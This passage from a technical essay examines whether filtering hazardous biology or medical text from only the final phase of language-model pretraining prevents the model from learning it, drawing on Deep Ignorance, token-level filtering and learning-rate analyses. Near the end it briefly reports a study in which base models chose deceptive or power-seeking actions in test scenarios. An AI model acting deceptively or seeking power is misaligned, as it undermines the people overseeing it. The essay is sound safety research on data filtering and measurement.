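| Source | Share of tokens | Documents | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from DCLM, not used earlier | 50.0% | 20.5 million | 1,220 |
| Academic papers | 22.9% | 31.1 million | 370 |
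| Flan (instructions with answers) | 16.9% | 28.6 million | 290 |
| Wikipedia | 7.4% | 6.2 million | 600 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.8% | 2.5 million | 570 |
| Synthetic biology, chemistry and physics questions | under 0.1% | 60,000 | 500 |

O'Brien and colleagues modelled this mixture on OLMo 2's but included more science, partly to raise WMDP-Bio scores. They wanted an unfiltered model that knew enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference. Academic papers make up almost four times as large a share as in OLMo 2's 50-billion-token mixture, but the recipe isn't unrealistic, since their share is only slightly larger than in OLMo 2's 300-billion-token mixture.

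Most of the documents that the filters removed from the final phase were academic papers. As a rough estimate, if the blocklist flagged web pages at the same rate as in the main stage, about 1.7 million of the 8.3 million flagged documents were web pages and 6.6 million came from other sources. If nearly all of those 6.6 million were academic papers, the blocklist flagged about one paper in five, compared with one web page in twelve. The overall rate rose only from 8.42 to 9.36 per cent because the instruction data contained little that the filter would catch.

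The narrowest filter gives a clearer picture because it ignores most passing mentions. It removed 0.94 per cent of documents in the main stage and 2.02 per cent in the final phase. The final phase held nearly a third of the documents this filter would remove, and perhaps 15 to 18 per cent of the tokens. The curated mixture was therefore a richer source of the target knowledge than the ordinary web text before it, even though it would pass as the higher-quality part of the training data. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection includes all 89 million documents of the unfiltered final mixture, so other researchers can check this with narrower filters.

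A developer who curates the final phase only for test scores may therefore increase the model's exposure to a dangerous topic just as the learning rate falls. Adding a topic filter to that phase would at least reverse the increase. This is the strongest practical argument for filtering late, though a fairly modest one.

### Preventing a late gain and undoing earlier learning

Withholding a topic from the final phase could have two separate effects. It could stop the model from getting any better at the topic, or it could make the model forget what it had already learned. To tell them apart, a researcher needs three scores on the topic:

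- *A*, the score just before the final phase
- *B*, the score after an ordinary final phase
- *C*, the score after a final phase with the topic removed

Filtering has prevented a late gain if *C* is below *B*. It has undone earlier learning only if *C* is also below *A*. If an experiment reports only *B* and *C*, a filter can appear to have removed knowledge when it only prevented a late gain.

EleutherAI reports that the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model's score on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio rose from 38 to 43 per cent over the final phase. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so a final-phase filter that prevented the entire gain would still leave the model well above guessing, at 38.

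The first effect seems more likely than the second because, if the final mixture never mentions viruses, no gradient pushes the model towards predicting virology badly. The model can still forget some virology as a side effect, because training on other text disturbs weights that also store it, but the developer doesn't control this forgetting, and whole-run filtering doesn't depend on it. *DETER* (2026), which tests another way of suppressing knowledge during pretraining, describes filtering as removing the "training signal altogether", which a late filter cannot do.

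### What "partial" can mean

It is natural to call final-phase filtering a partial version of whole-run filtering, but the word can refer to quite different quantities.

The final phase was 9 per cent of the tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, about 1 per cent in each OLMo 2 run and around a third of pretraining in Loopie. But filtering may matter more at some points in training than at others. *DETER* notes that an intervention's effect can depend on when it begins, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most of the gains from filtering come early. If that holds generally, a filter that starts in the last tenth of a run achieves less than a tenth of the benefit of filtering the whole run.

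The final phase can account for a larger share of exposures than of training time, as the 19 and 32 per cent figures show. Its share of exposures depends on the filter, the mixture and the unit of counting, and it varies from fact to fact. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, nineteen of them in the final phase, late filtering leaves it in eighty-one. But *Deep Ignorance* used only web text in its main stage and held back its dedicated collection of academic papers until the end. Some technical details may have appeared only in those papers, and a final-phase filter would remove every exposure to those details. Such cases should be rarer in OLMo 2, whose main corpus already included academic papers.

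Developers care about the effect on the finished model, which neither fraction determines. If eighty-one documents are enough to learn a fact, removing the other nineteen changes nothing. The effect may also differ between knowledge and dispositions, the tendencies to behave in certain ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. Filtering the same fraction of the run and of the exposures could therefore have a large effect on knowledge and almost none on dispositions.

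## How much does the last tenth of training weigh in the finished model?

The last tenth of the training steps can have anywhere from 5 to 63 per cent of the total influence on the finished model, depending on the learning-rate schedule. Steps taken at a low learning rate move the weights less. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which gradually reduces the contribution of earlier steps.

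### The weights as a running average

At step *t*, AdamW multiplies each weight θ by a number just below one and then moves it against the gradient:

θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ − ηₜuₜ

Here ηₜ is the learning rate at that step and uₜ is a smoothed, rescaled version of the gradient. The constant λ, the weight decay, sets how fast the weights shrink, and a common value is 0.1. Writing xₜ for −uₜ/λ turns the equation into

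θₜ = (1 − ηₜλ) θₜ₋₁ + ηₜλxₜ

The two factors add up to one, so each new weight is an average of the old weight and the latest update. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use this view to work out how much of each update survives to the end of training. The update at step *i* enters with weight ηᵢλ, and every later step *j* multiplies what is left of it by 1 − ηⱼλ. Its coefficient in the finished model is therefore

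cᵢ = ηᵢλ ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ),

where the product runs over every step *j* after *i*.

Each step multiplies the weight of the earlier average by 1 − ηλ, which is very nearly e^(−ηλ) when ηλ is small. Over a whole stretch at the end of the run, that weight falls to about e^(−λS), where *S* is the sum of the learning rates in the stretch. The stretch itself has the remaining weight, about 1 − e^(−λS).

Bergsma and colleagues describe a run by its timescale, τ = 1/(ηλ*T*), where η is the peak learning rate and *T* the number of steps. This is roughly the fraction of the run over which AdamW averages. Take τ = 0.1 and leave out the warmup. If the learning rate never falls, λS over the last tenth is 1. If the rate stays at its peak until then and falls linearly to zero, λS is 0.5. If it has been falling linearly since the start, the last tenth begins at a tenth of the peak and λS is only 0.05. The shares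 of the average, in per cent, are as follows:

| Part of the run | Linear decay over the whole run | Constant, then linear decay over the last tenth | Constant throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, with the starting weights | 29 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 to 80 per cent | 53 | 21 | 13 |
| 80 to 90 per cent | 13 | 38 | 23 |
| Last tenth | 5 | 39 | 63 |

With a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak learning rate, the last tenth of training has about 10 per cent of the weight in the finished model. If the learning rate decays linearly over the whole run, updates made about 68 per cent of the way through have the most weight, because earlier updates have had longer to fade and later ones are small to begin with.

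A developer can change these shares a great deal by restarting the learning rate. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues let the rate fall from 0.0003 to 0.000012 over the 119,209 steps of the main stage, then raised it back to 0.0003 and lowered it to zero along a cosine over the 11,921 steps of the final phase. With a weight decay of 0.1, λS for the final phase is 0.1 × 0.00015 × 11,921, or 0.18, which gives that phase 16 per cent of the average. If the rate had kept falling from its value at the end of the main stage, the final phase would have had less than 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that the optimiser shrinks the weights directly, as AdamW does, although the paper lists it only as "Adam".

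By the same arithmetic, the main stage carries about 71 per cent of the average and the random starting weights the other 13. The starting weights contain no knowledge, so these shares don't measure how much knowledge each stage contributed. Updates also differ in what they add, since one late update may repeat what thousands of earlier ones did while another completes a skill. By EleutherAI's figures, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above guessing on WMDP-Bio and gained 5 of those points during the final phase. That phase therefore produced 28 per cent of the points above guessing, with 9 per cent of the tokens and 16 per cent of the average.

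### The training re-evaluation curve

Bergsma and colleagues also measured directly how well a finished model fits the text from each point in its training. They froze the final weights θ_T and computed the loss again on every training batch B_t, in the original order. The result is the training re-evaluation curve, or TREC:

L_re(*t*) = L(B_t; θ_T)

All the batches come from the same mixture, so they are equally hard on average, and differences along the curve reflect when the model trained on them. If the model retained every batch equally well, the curve would be flat. In practice, the loss on early batches is about the same as on text the model has never seen. The curve then dips, usually in the later part of the run, and rises again if the learning rate becomes very small.

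To test whether the dip marks the best place for valuable text, the team trained 30 models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each. Each model saw 45 billion tokens of general text with no GitHub code and 5 billion from a blend that was 30 per cent GitHub code. The team trained ten models under each of three learning-rate schedules, placing the code blend in a different tenth of the run each time, and measured the loss on unseen text from the same blend. Under every schedule, the best model was the one that trained on the code blend where the curve was lowest.

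One schedule cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of the steps. The best place for code was just before the cut, even though the ordinary training loss kept falling afterwards, so a developer looking only at that loss would probably have put the code in the wrong place. With a linear decay to zero, the last tenth was the best of the ten positions, but the curve turned upwards within it, which suggests that the best point was slightly before the end. Most curated datasets are much smaller than a tenth of the run, so they should do better there than at the very end.

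The result for linear decay doesn't follow from the running average alone. The settings of these runs work out at a τ of about 0.1, for which the last tenth carries only about 5 per cent of the average. Bergsma and colleagues explain the difference by drift. The optimiser computes each update for the weights as they are at that moment, and as the other weights change, the old update becomes less useful for the batch that produced it. They add a correction to the formula:

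predicted TREC = 1 − *c*(*t*)^*p* · *t*^*m*

Here *t* is the fraction of training completed and *c*(*t*) is the coefficient from the running average. The exponent *p* is fixed at 0.5, and *m* sets how strongly the formula discounts older updates. With τ = 0.1 and linear decay, the predicted curve reaches its lowest point 68 per cent of the way through the run when *m* is 0, 79 per cent when *m* is 1 and 90 per cent when *m* is 4. The team found that *m* depends on τ and on the number of training tokens per parameter. A rule fitted to models of 111 million parameters predicted the shape of the curve for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters, with a correlation of about 0.98.

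The formula may also explain why Meta failed to improve its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by annealing on school maths questions. Meta thought the model already reasoned too well to benefit. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the learning rate fell from 0.0000008 to zero over 40 million tokens, or about three steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, those steps account for roughly a ten-millionth of the average. Even if Meta meant 40 billion tokens, the final phase would account for about one part in ten thousand. The formula's explanation assumes that Meta's side experiment used the same schedule as the released model. Unlike Meta's explanation, it also fits the large gain of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on the same test, because that model's final phase had a much higher learning rate.

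Bergsma and colleagues then tried the method on a larger model, with 3.9 billion parameters, that had already been trained on 900 billion tokens. They raised the learning rate again and trained for another 18 billion tokens, 1.3 billion of them from a blend rich in mathematics. At all three learning rates they tried, placing this blend halfway through the extra training, where the curve was low, gave a lower loss on mathematical web pages than placing it at the end. The differences were small, as expected, since the blend made up only 0.14 per cent of the training. At the highest rate, the model ended up worse than before the extra training, even with the blend placed halfway through.

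The curve is more useful for deciding where to place data within one run than for choosing between schedules. Some positions under one schedule had a higher re-evaluation loss than positions under another, but gave better results on unseen code. A model can fit a batch closely by memorising it, which helps little with new text. The dip also becomes shallower as tokens per parameter increase. The placement test used about 80 tokens per parameter, as *Deep Ignorance* did, whereas the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used more than 500. The position of any one batch probably matters less in a model trained for that long.

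### How learning-rate decay wastes late data

Developers save their best text for the end and lower the learning rate at the same time, so the text they value most moves the weights least. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested how much this costs. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted so that the documents with the best quality scores came last. Average scores on eight tests were as follows:

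| Learning rate | Shuffled | Best text last |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, then decay to near zero | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with the last six checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Sorting the text by quality raised test scores by a point when the learning rate stayed constant, but not when it decayed. Averaging the checkpoints reduces the noise that decay would otherwise remove, without shrinking the late updates. The best final learning rate was about a third of the peak for sorted text and close to zero for shuffled text. A point is a small difference on tests like these, but the same pattern appeared with another measure of quality and another corpus.

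*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a more direct test, with more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a model of 630 million parameters was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens, of which a fixed share, between 10 and 48 per cent, was mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, starting the mathematics early and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. With a constant learning rate, the ranking reversed, and a final stretch of pure mathematics did best. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) had also found a benefit from mixing in the original training text.

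The best schedule kept the learning rate high when the mathematics phase began and lowered it later. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay covered between 10 and 40 per cent of that phase. This fits the finding in *Index SLM Technical Report* that late curated data helped under WSD but not under cosine decay.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) found that a linear decay to zero gave a lower loss than WSD. This is compatible with the results above because the comparison used the same kind of text throughout, so there was no curated late data whose effect a low learning rate could reduce. The paper also found a drawback to keeping the rate above zero. Models that finished at a constant learning rate, or at a tenth of the peak, fitted the last part of their training data too closely, while models whose rate fell to zero did not.

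Some developers may stop decaying the learning rate for other reasons. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models of 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if the learning rate had stayed constant through the end of pretraining. If this practice spreads, the text at the end of pretraining will have a larger effect on the finished model, and so will filtering that text.

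### Recent facts and older ones

All of these experiments measured loss or general test scores. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of training affects a model's knowledge of particular facts. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters on web pages in the order a crawler collected them from 2018 to 2025, with about 315 billion tokens from each year. The learning rate stayed constant until the last 30,000 steps, about a twentieth of the run, when it decayed. They trained a second model on shuffled pages from 2020 to 2024.

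The team tested both models on about 7,000 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year. Most of the wrong options were correct answers for neighbouring years. After training on each year's data, the first model did best on facts from just before the end of the data it had seen, and it partly forgot older facts as training went on. The shuffled model did best on facts from 2015 and 2020 and little better than guessing on facts from 2024. Older facts probably had an advantage in the shuffled model because pages that stay online appear in crawl after crawl.

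A model can therefore learn enough from the last eighth of its training to change which answer it prefers. The forgetting is harder to interpret, because the newer pages competed with the old answer by naming a new coach, rather than just leaving the old one out. The model also showed less forgetting of the older facts when it had to write the answer than when it chose from a list.

In one further run, Fabre and colleagues took the model trained on pages up to 2021 and ran the final decay on pages from 2024. Its average on general tests was 73.2, compared with 71.7 when the decay used pages from 2021. That is a useful gain from changing only the decay data, but general tests don't measure whether the model learned the facts of 2024 or lost those of 2021. Repeating the experiment with questions about both years would come close to testing final-phase filtering.

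### Early text can have lasting effects

Several experiments have found that what a model trains on first makes a lasting difference, even though the running average gives early text almost no weight. With τ = 0.1 and linear decay, the first tenth of the run gets about 1 per cent of the weight, and the re-evaluation curve also shows little trace of individual early batches.

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters learned English less well if they had first trained on code, mathematics or other languages. Order also mattered when English came first and specialised text second. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2026), models that began with text sorted by difficulty and then trained in random order kept an advantage of up to 3.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the influence of individual training examples and found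 that it was high during warmup, low for a long stretch, and gradually higher towards the end. Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge that this disagrees with their own results for early batches.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each method measures. The running average treats updates as separate contributions, but the optimiser computes each update from weights that earlier updates produced. Early text can therefore shape thousands of later updates after its own have faded from the average. The re-evaluation curve doesn't capture this influence either, because it measures how well the model fits a particular batch. If the model learned something general from an early batch, it will do equally well on batches it has never seen, and the curve will look as though the early batch had no lasting effect.

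In a 2023 study of the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues found that the passages a model could recite word for word were spread almost evenly through its training. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that exact recall is too coarse a measure to pick up the differences in their own curves. It still matters for a safety filter, because a recipe or a gene sequence is dangerous only if the details are right.

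Models can retain traces of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on six similar datasets about named people and things, one after another. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could tell early names from late ones about 90 per cent of the time, so the later training had not erased the early material.

The order of training data may also matter less in larger models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three sorted orders in Pythia models and found that differences in training stability narrowed as the models grew. The same may not be true of differences in knowledge.

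### Adding text late and removing it late

Text added late in pretraining has to change the weights to have an effect, which takes a reasonably high learning rate. Removing a topic late only takes updates away, so any forgetting of that topic is a side effect of training on other text, and this effect is also smaller at a low learning rate.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* analyses a simple theoretical model in which some weights serve both web text and mathematics, some only mathematics and some only web text. When training on web text stops, the web-only weights no longer receive a gradient, so they stop changing. With AdamW, however, weight decay would shrink them by about 16 per cent with the *Deep Ignorance* settings and by less than 1 per cent without the restart. A real network doesn't divide its weights so neatly and would probably forget more,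 but nothing in this analysis suggests that it would forget the topic completely.

Models forget some of what they stop seeing. Luo and colleagues also trained on text sorted from best to worst, with a constant learning rate. As the text got worse, the loss on good text began to rise. They speculate that developers could use this forgetting to weaken the effects of toxic documents that slip through a filter, by placing them early in training. Bergsma and colleagues likewise propose studying whether undesirable text does less harm when it is placed far from the lowest point of the curve. Filtering the final phase is one way to keep such text away from that point, provided that the point falls within the final phase.

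The placement test also approximates a test of removing data. Wherever the team inserted code, it displaced a tenth of the run's general text, and they measured each model's loss on general text as well. That loss was highest when the missing text would have come at the lowest learning rate, which under a linear decay to zero was in the last tenth of training. By this measure, a filter that covers only one tenth of training has the most effect at the end, where final-phase filtering would put it. But all these models trained on general text for the other nine-tenths, so the test only compares short gaps at different points in training and can't show how a late gap compares with never seeing the text at all.

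All 30 models that trained on the code blend had lower loss on code than a model that never trained on it. This was true even of the models that saw the blend only in the first tenth of the run, mostly while the learning rate was still warming up, and then trained on general text for the other 90 per cent. The general text included some code, since 3.5 per cent of it came from Stack Exchange, and this may have helped preserve what the models had learned. If text about pathogens behaves the same way, a model that trains on it until the last 10 per cent of the run should retain far more of what it learned.

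## Does filtering only the final phase keep a model from knowing something?

The best available evidence suggests that filtering only the final phase does little to keep a model from knowing about a subject that runs through the whole corpus. In the most direct test, reported in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford switched a filter on at different points in a training run. A filter that started 40 per cent of the way through was already about ten times less effective than one that ran from the beginning.

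### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Rathi and Radford didn't have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to keep smaller models from learning medicine without reducing their knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus selected for educational value, because even their largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text.

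Most filters discard whole documents, but this one works on single tokens. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of text by looking for medical features in another language model's internal activations, then trained a small classifier on those labels and ran it over the corpus. Only about 23 per cent of documents contained no medical tokens, and only about half the tokens were medical in the documents that a document-level filter would discard. A document-level filter therefore misses many medical sentences and removes a lot of non-medical text.

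The experiments used two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context, but they don't count towards the loss, so it isn't trained to predict them. In a sentence about a nurse who inserts a catheter before lunch, the model would be trained to predict "before lunch" but not "catheter". Removal also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

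### Measuring ignorance in compute

A rise in loss is hard to interpret, because an increase of a few tenths could mean that a model knows slightly less or far less. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into loss-matched compute. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot medical loss against training compute on logarithmic axes. For a filtered model trained with compute *C*_f, they use the plot to find the smaller amount of compute, *C*_b, at which an unfiltered model has the same medical loss. The slowdown is the ratio *C*_f/*C*_b.

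In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal slowed the learning of medicine about 7,000-fold and document filtering about 30-fold. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. This implies that the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as a 22-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, and the model trained with document filtering did about as well as one with 330 million parameters. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

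The filtered models also lacked medical knowledge in practice. After some training on multiple-choice questions, they scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in unrelated subjects stayed about the same. When asked how adults usually catch botulism, one model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as the causes.

### Starting the filter late

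All of those filters ran from the first step. Rathi and Radford tested later starts because some developers would find it cheaper to filter only the mid-training or post-training data. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters and switched on loss masking partway through. Delaying the filter by 40 per cent of the run made it about ten times less effective, measured in loss-matched compute. They describe filtering only towards the end as exponentially worse than filtering throughout.

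If the decline is a true exponential, each delay of 40 per cent of the run reduces the filter's effect by another factor of ten, and a filter that starts when training ends has no effect. By this rough estimate, a filter on the last tenth would slow the learning of medicine by a factor of 10^(0.1/0.4), or about 1.8. A model with 521 million parameters would then predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 390 million. For a final phase as short as OLMo 2's, which was 1.3 per cent of the run, the factor would be 1.08.

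Another estimate of the slowdown comes from supposing that the model stops learning medicine when the filter starts but forgets nothing. It would then finish knowing about as much medicine as it did nine-tenths of the way through training, a slowdown of about 1.1. Both estimates are crude, and the exponential one extrapolates from a single ratio, but both are tiny compared with the slowdowns that whole-run filtering achieved in the largest models.

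An experiment with deliberately bad labels may help explain why filtering is so much less effective when it starts late. Rathi and Radford took their best classifier, which already disagreed with the reference labels 11 per cent of the time, and flipped some of its decisions at random. A small increase in errors made the filter much weaker, and each further increase weakened it less. Models apparently learn a lot from the first medical text that gets past a filter, and a filter that starts in the last tenth of training has already let nine-tenths of the medical text through.

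The timing test was limited to small models. Whole-run filtering became more effective as models grew, so the disadvantage of starting late may be larger at commercial scale. Commercial models also train on many more tokens per parameter, so they would have trained on far more text about a topic before the final phase began.

However, the learning rate followed a cosine down to a tenth of its peak, which gives late text little weight. Filtering late should have more effect under a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, or after a learning rate restart as in *Deep Ignorance*. The corpus also stayed the same throughout training, whereas a curated final mixture can be richer in the target topic than the earlier text.

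Medicine is also a very broad target. The medical loss in this experiment is an average over the tokens of PubMed articles, and much of their predictability comes from vocabulary and common knowledge that recur throughout the corpus. A model could keep nearly all of that and still lose a rarely mentioned laboratory detail, with little effect on the average.

### What *Deep Ignorance* tested

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are more than ten times larger than those in the timing test, and they went through a realistic final phase. O'Brien and colleagues also varied the filter separately in each stage, between the strict version and the milder one that lets a classifier return some flagged documents. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, and lower scores on proxy knowledge mean that the filter worked better:

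| Main stage | Final phase | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, cloze | Proxy average | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 56.05 |
| Strict | Strict | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 55.53 |
| Strict | Mild | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 57.88 |
| Mild | Mild | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 57.37 |
| Mild | Strict | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 56.22 |

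The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that models can answer through shortcuts, such as picking the odd one out. The cloze version doesn't show the model the options, and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

All four combinations of filters lowered the average proxy score by 9 or 10 points, with little change in general knowledge. Tightening the final-phase filter had no consistent effect. It lowered the proxy average by 0.5 points when the main-stage filter was strict and raised it by 0.5 when the main-stage filter was mild. Tightening the main-stage filter lowered the average by 1.1 points when the final-phase filter was strict and by 0.1 when it was mild. Each combination was trained only once, so these differences are too small to mean much.

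The final phase could still matter despite those figures, because the mild filter also removes documents. In the combination of strict and mild, it removed 4.96 per cent of the documents in the final phase, and the team replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had judged harmless. Tightening the filter therefore mostly removes documents that contain little information about biological threats.

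More importantly, every filtered model in the table also had a filtered main stage. The table lacks the case that matters here, a model trained on unfiltered data for 500 billion tokens and then put through a filtered final phase. It also lacks the reverse, a model with a filtered main stage and an unfiltered final phase, which would show how much a model can learn from the curated mixture alone. Nobody appears to have published a run with only the final phase filtered, although another team could start one from the unfiltered checkpoint that O'Brien and colleagues released.

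Other studies of filtering also remove the target text from the start. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. On a test of harmful capabilities, filtering cut the models' margin over random guessing by a third. In *Deep Ignorance*, the corresponding cut on multiple-choice questions was 35 to 50 per cent. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach to models of protein sequences, removing viral proteins and training on about 315 billion tokens.

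### The most favourable reading for a late filter

The unfiltered model's score on multiple-choice questions rose from 38 to 43 per cent during the final phase, which gives some idea of what the missing run might show. If a late filter prevented the whole gain, the model would finish at 38 per cent, compared with 34 to 37 per cent for the models filtered throughout training. On this test, filtering only the last tenth of training could therefore provide more than half the benefit of filtering all of it, which is much better than the medical experiments would suggest.

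It is probably too generous, though. A topic filter can only prevent the part of the gain that came from text on the topic. The final phase also included a falling learning rate and a lot of practice in answering questions, both of which raised OLMo 2's scores without teaching it the tested subject. A model with a filtered final phase would get the same help and could use it to answer questions about the virology it had read earlier, so it would most likely score between 38 and 43.

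Multiple-choice questions also understate what whole-run filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for such questions, which would help even a model that knows none of the facts. On the cloze questions, where those tricks are less useful, whole-run filtering cut scores from 36 per cent to roughly chance. To match that, a late filter would have to make the model forget what it had learned by the end of the main stage.

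The team also tested whether the filtered models had knowledge that ordinary questions didn't reveal. They gave the models 16 example questions with answers, and in a separate test they searched automatically for a string of characters that would draw out correct answers. Neither method drew out much knowledge on cloze questions, as one would expect if the models had never learned the material. Both methods should draw out more from a model filtered only in the final phase, because it would have seen the material earlier in training.

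### Why absence does not erase

A model learns by following gradients, and text that is missing from a batch contributes no gradient. Suppose the model takes a small step of size η on ordinary text. Write *g*_o for the gradient of the loss on that text and *g*_v for the gradient of the loss on virology. Under plain gradient descent, the loss on virology changes by approximately

−η *g*_v · *g*_o.

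If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and the model's knowledge of virology stays as it was. If the texts share something, such as cell biology or English grammar, the product is positive and the model gets slightly better at virology without training on any. The model forgets virology only to the extent that the two kinds of text change the same weights in opposite directions.

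A training step on virology text would have lowered the virology loss by about η|*g*_v|². Filtering out that text only prevents this reduction. Filtering from the first step is enough to keep the model from learning virology, because the weights start out random. By the final phase, the weights already contain the knowledge, and filtering doesn't remove it. The lasting benefit of early code in the placement test is consistent with this.

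To remove knowledge, a developer has to train against it. *DETER* describes a way to do this during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of their corpus with the most medical content. Every 50 steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which changes the weights to raise the medical loss. This reverses the sign in the formula above, so each such step adds to the loss in proportion to |*g*_v|².

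In a model with about a billion parameters, filtering alone raised the loss on the correct answers to medical questions by 1.27 compared with an unfiltered model. Filtering with gradient ascent raised it by 4.09. The loss on general text was almost unchanged, though the model got slightly worse at biology.

Glarou and Jaggi also varied when gradient ascent began while keeping the number of ascent steps the same. Suppression that began 60 per cent of the way through took more later training to undo than suppression from the start. They suggest that early in training a model hasn't yet separated medicine from its other skills, so suppressing medicine damages those skills too, and that gradient ascent has a clearer target once they are separate. A filter doesn't target anything in the weights, so it doesn't get this benefit from starting late, and delaying it makes it weaker.

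### Rare facts

Later training can make a model forget earlier text as a side effect, and it forgets some kinds of text to a large degree. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), researchers trained a speech recognition model on random phrases, each repeated 20 times, and removed the phrases after 50,000 steps. Within another 10,000 steps, the phrases had become about 330 times harder to guess from the model. After 40,000 more, they were only slightly easier to guess than phrases the model had never trained on.

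Language models behave similarly, at least to some extent. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion parameters, repeating each one up to 256 times. In six runs, they placed this text at different stages of the 100-billion-token training. They found that a model can forget sensitive text that no longer appears in its training data, and they recommend putting such text early in training. Following that advice would leave the final phase free of sensitive text, much as filtering that phase would.

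Late filtering may have a real effect on facts that appear only a few times. How much it affects dangerous knowledge depends on how isolated the facts are. No other sentence makes a random phrase or an invented birthday more predictable. The fact that a certain virus spreads through the air, however, appears in many wordings and alongside related facts that imply it. Exact quantities, temperatures and gene sequences are more like the random phrase, and they are often what someone would need to carry out a dangerous procedure. Filtering the final phase might therefore weaken a model's recall of a protocol's details but leave its general understanding of the protocol intact. None of the filtering experiments has tested for this.

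Filtering only the final phase may not reliably keep a model from knowing something. That phase is short, and its low learning rate slows forgetting as well as learning. The Pythia models could recite passages from early in training about as often as later ones. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. A text that appears only once in trillions of tokens may therefore leave little trace even without a filter.

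A model can also recover text it seemed to have forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which e-mail addresses researchers could extract from a model during training. Some addresses that had become impossible to extract could be extracted again at later checkpoints, after the model had trained on text that shared fragments with them. The model must have kept some trace of those addresses in the meantime. A filtered final mixture will usually still contain plenty of related biology, which might restore the details the developer hoped the model would forget.

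How a model first learned something may also affect how easily it forgets it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that mixing post-training examples into the pretraining of a 135-million-parameter model helped it retain what those examples taught when it was later fine-tuned on something else. The experiment was small, and it concerned examples that developers want a model to keep. But if early, repeated exposure also makes unwanted knowledge more durable, a topic that appears throughout the main corpus would be among the hardest for a late filter to remove.

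### Facts that only the curated sources teach

Late filtering is much more likely to work when a fact first appears in the final phase, as may be true of some details in the academic papers used in *Deep Ignorance*. The model has not already learned the fact, so late filtering works exactly as whole-run filtering would.

Some of the unfiltered model's 5-point gain may well come from facts that first appeared in its training data in those papers. But web pages often summarise or copy what papers report, so a developer can't assume that a fact is missing from the main corpus just because the original paper is. Checking would mean searching the main corpus for paraphrases of the fact, which is most of the work of filtering the whole run.

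## Do dispositions follow the text a model sees last?

Dispositions follow the text a model sees last to some extent. In one study, half a billion tokens about well-behaved AI, added in the last 1 per cent of training, almost stopped a base model from choosing deceptive or power-seeking actions in test scenarios. But a second study found that models adopted a set of written values more fully when training on those values began at the start of pretraining. Both teams tested adding text late, whereas a final-phase filter removes it, and the first study found that adding and removing text had very different effects.

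A model's dispositions may be easier to change late in pretraining than its knowledge. A model trained on the web can already continue a story with either an honest machine or a treacherous one, so late text only has to change which continuation is more likely.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

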